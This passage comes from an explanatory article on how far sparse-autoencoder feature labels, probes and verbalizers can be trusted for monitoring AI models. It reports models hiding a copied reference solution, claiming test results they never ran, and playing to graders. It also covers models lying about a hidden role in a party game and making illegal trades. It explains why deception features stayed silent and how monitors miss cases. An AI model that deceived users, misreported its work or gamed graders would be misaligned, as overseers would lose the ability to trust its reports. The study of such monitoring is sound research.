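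A probe's label comes from the examples used to make it, so nobody has to guess the concept from a feature's neighbors. The probe may still respond to other things. A probe for "feeling bored" unexpectedly flagged a case of reward hacking, in which the model had used a reference solution from the project's history without telling the user. The flag led to a real finding, but the label's literal meaning did little to explain the episode.

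Anthropic also states more clearly that a verbal description, on its own, indicates that the model is associating its situation with a concept but doesn't show that the model is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. The description of the guilt feature needed the same caveat.

The researchers tried again to measure awareness of graders with SAEs, and failed. They suggest that the features may not exist in their dictionaries, or that their procedure for interpreting features may be inadequate. Either could happen because the concept is a combination of simpler ones. They had more success with several methods together:

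- The verbalizer described 50 random tokens from each transcript, and Claude judged whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader.
- Directions made from contrasting prompts agreed with these judgments on average, in the training environments where such awareness was common.
- Subtracting similar directions made the model less likely to advertise its own good conduct or declare that it had followed instructions. It also lowered the model's reward.

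This is better evidence than a label, because two detection methods agree and an intervention has an effect consistent with them. But the intervention mostly changed how the model presented its work, and the experiments used a somewhat different version of the model.

Anthropic compared three measures of a model's awareness of being tested: probes, verbal descriptions and the model's answers to follow-up questions. The measures were only weakly correlated. Anthropic suggests that they may capture different aspects of the concept, or that some may be noisy or flawed. If researchers can't tell which explanation is right, they shouldn't use a transcript's score on one measure alone to decide whether the model recognized a test.

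Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an investigation that started from transcripts behavioral monitoring had already flagged as concerning. The investigator compared the verbalizer's descriptions of the model's activations with the model's text to look for differences, Claude clustered the findings, and people reviewed them. In one session, the model reported test results although it had no means of running code, and the descriptions at those tokens referred to invented results. Anyone could confirm from the transcript that the model had not run the tests, so only the claim about its internal state depended on the verbalizer.

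Starting from behavior reduces the number of transcripts in which a misleading label is the only reason for suspicion. But it can't find misconduct that leaves no visible sign, and finding such misconduct is one of the main reasons to look inside a model. Anthropic doesn't attribute the change to problems with feature labels, so the change alone isn't evidence that the earlier labels were wrong.

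### Features for deception that stay silent

The system cards mostly concern features that activated. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked instead for failures in which a model lies but the features labeled as deception do not activate.

The test was adapted from a party game in which players have hidden loyalties. The model received a transcript of five invented rounds and the start of a sixth, in which it was secretly the leader of the minority team. The other players then asked directly which team it was on. Telling the truth would probably lose the game, but lying broke a rule that nobody enforced. All 38 models in the main test lied at least once. All six models tested on a version about snails and slugs, designed to remove the political content, also lied at least once.

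The researchers first examined Gemma 2 with an SAE from Gemma Scope. They searched the automatic labels for words like "deception" and "manipulation", then checked whether the matching features fired during the lies. Features labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" did not fire in most examples. Only one feature, for secrecy in interactions, fired reliably.

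Next, they steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 features, including ones for deception, dishonesty, scheming and identity. The steering strength ranged from −1, which suppresses a feature as far as possible, to +1. The model kept lying about its team at both ends of the range, even when they adjusted a feature for "tactical deception and misdirection methods". By contrast, suppressing a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

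The contrast with bananas suggests that the tool worked and that the problem was specific to deception. Examples containing a topic's characteristic words are a good guide to that topic, but a lie may contain no characteristic words. Whether "I am a Snail" is false depends only on the player's role, so a feature for passages about betrayal would not obviously fire on it.

There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but made the output much less coherent. Maximizing a feature for "articles and linking words in formal declarations" led to guilty confessions, an effect nobody would predict from its label. Maximizing a feature for people falling for trickery could induce lies on prompts that didn't normally produce them. So labels related to deception were sometimes relevant, but they were unreliable for controlling lying.

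DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success without labels. They gave Llama 70B 149 prompts about insider trading and sorted its responses by whether the model made the trade, found it but didn't make it, or refused. Then they compared average SAE activations between the responses that traded and those that refused:

|mean activation when trading − mean activation when refusing|

The paper reports that the features with the largest differences showed distinct patterns for the two groups, and that the groups also separated on t-SNE maps. Both results appeared with an SAE for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and with one for the 70-billion-parameter model.

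This is weaker evidence about deception than it may seem. The comparison was between trading and refusing, and a model can trade illegally without lying about it. The top features in the smaller model's SAE had labels about quantities in structured data, market regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. These features might reflect only differences in wording between the two groups. Each SAE also had about 65,000 features, so at a significance threshold of 0.001, one would expect about 65 to differ between the small groups by chance alone. A better test would choose the features using some of the prompts and then use them to classify the rest.

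DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Each model played 2 to 30 games, and the researchers lost some records when a hosting service closed. They told the models to play ruthlessly to win, so the study provides little evidence about how often models lie unprompted. A deception feature might also fail to activate because the model is playing a character, though a monitor would need to detect deception in that setting too. The results cover only particular SAEs for two model families.

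The study also tested only labels, not everything an SAE can detect. The researchers picked features by searching their labels for words, while Anthropic used contrastive pairs. Comparing honest and dishonest answers in the same game might have revealed a feature that the automatic labels described as something else or didn't describe at all. The study does show that a list of labels containing "deception" is a poor basis for concluding that a model is honest.

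### Which judgment does an error spoil?

The mistake that an error in a label causes depends on the decision the label is used for. The table lists each error, the judgment it undermines, and a check that would catch it.

| Error | Judgment it spoils | Check | When a neighborhood explanation is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | "The model misbehaved here" | Read a random sample of the flagged transcripts | To choose what a person reads next |
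| Missed behavior | "The model did nothing wrong" | Run the monitor on known cases | As an addition to other monitors |
| Wrong direction of effect | "Suppressing this feature makes the model safer" | Steer both ways, at several strengths, with unrelated features as controls | When nobody plans to change the feature |
| Too broad a label | "The model regarded this as wrong" | Test similar cases that lack the concept, and weak activations | To sort transcripts by rough topic |

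False alarms are easiest to tolerate if a person reads each flagged transcript before anyone acts on it. In the earlier example, where 7% of flags were correct, a reviewer would read about 14 transcripts for each real case. That may be worthwhile, since finding one by reading at random would take about 1,000. But the number of flags would be a poor estimate of how common the behavior is. The monitor would flag about 1.1% of transcripts when only 0.1% contained the behavior, so a company that reported every flag as an incident would overstate the number of incidents more than tenfold.

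Flagged transcripts don't include the cases a monitor missed, so researchers need cases found some other way, such as the transcripts that Anthropic's behavioral monitoring flagged in September. If a monitor catches all 30 known cases, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence, and higher for kinds of misbehavior that the 30 cases don't represent. Similarly, a feature can fail to fire on texts that look just like its examples, which is a problem of feature sensitivity.

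In one Claude Mythos Preview episode, the model ran a search that was too broad and came across an answer it had been told not to look at. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, and Anthropic took this to suggest an accident. Features for cheating did fire once the answer appeared, so the SAE could detect something relevant in that transcript. This makes the earlier lack of worrying features more informative than it was in the party game. But a feature that responds to having forbidden information may not respond to planning to get it. Before treating this as evidence of an accident, one would want to see which features fire when a model runs such a search on purpose.

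An error about the direction of an effect doesn't matter for detection, so the "unsafe and risky code" feature can help find dangerous episodes even though amplifying it sometimes prevents them. The error is serious if a company wants to make a model safer by suppressing the feature, because in some contexts suppressing it could remove the warning that leads to refusal. Testing one strength on one transcript would not be enough, since the effect can reverse at higher strengths and differ between settings. The unrelated controls are also needed, as the emoticon feature showed.

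Overly broad labels are most harmful when they become statements about motives. "Guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" is a specific phrase, but applying it to a coding session goes beyond what the examples can support. The best test cases differ in only one respect, such as the same workaround with and without permission, or the same statement from a player for whom it is true and one for whom it is false. Researchers should also test moments when the feature is only weakly active, where labels tend to fit worst. Without such tests, it is more accurate to report that a feature whose top examples concern guilt was active during the workaround than that the model regarded the workaround as wrong.
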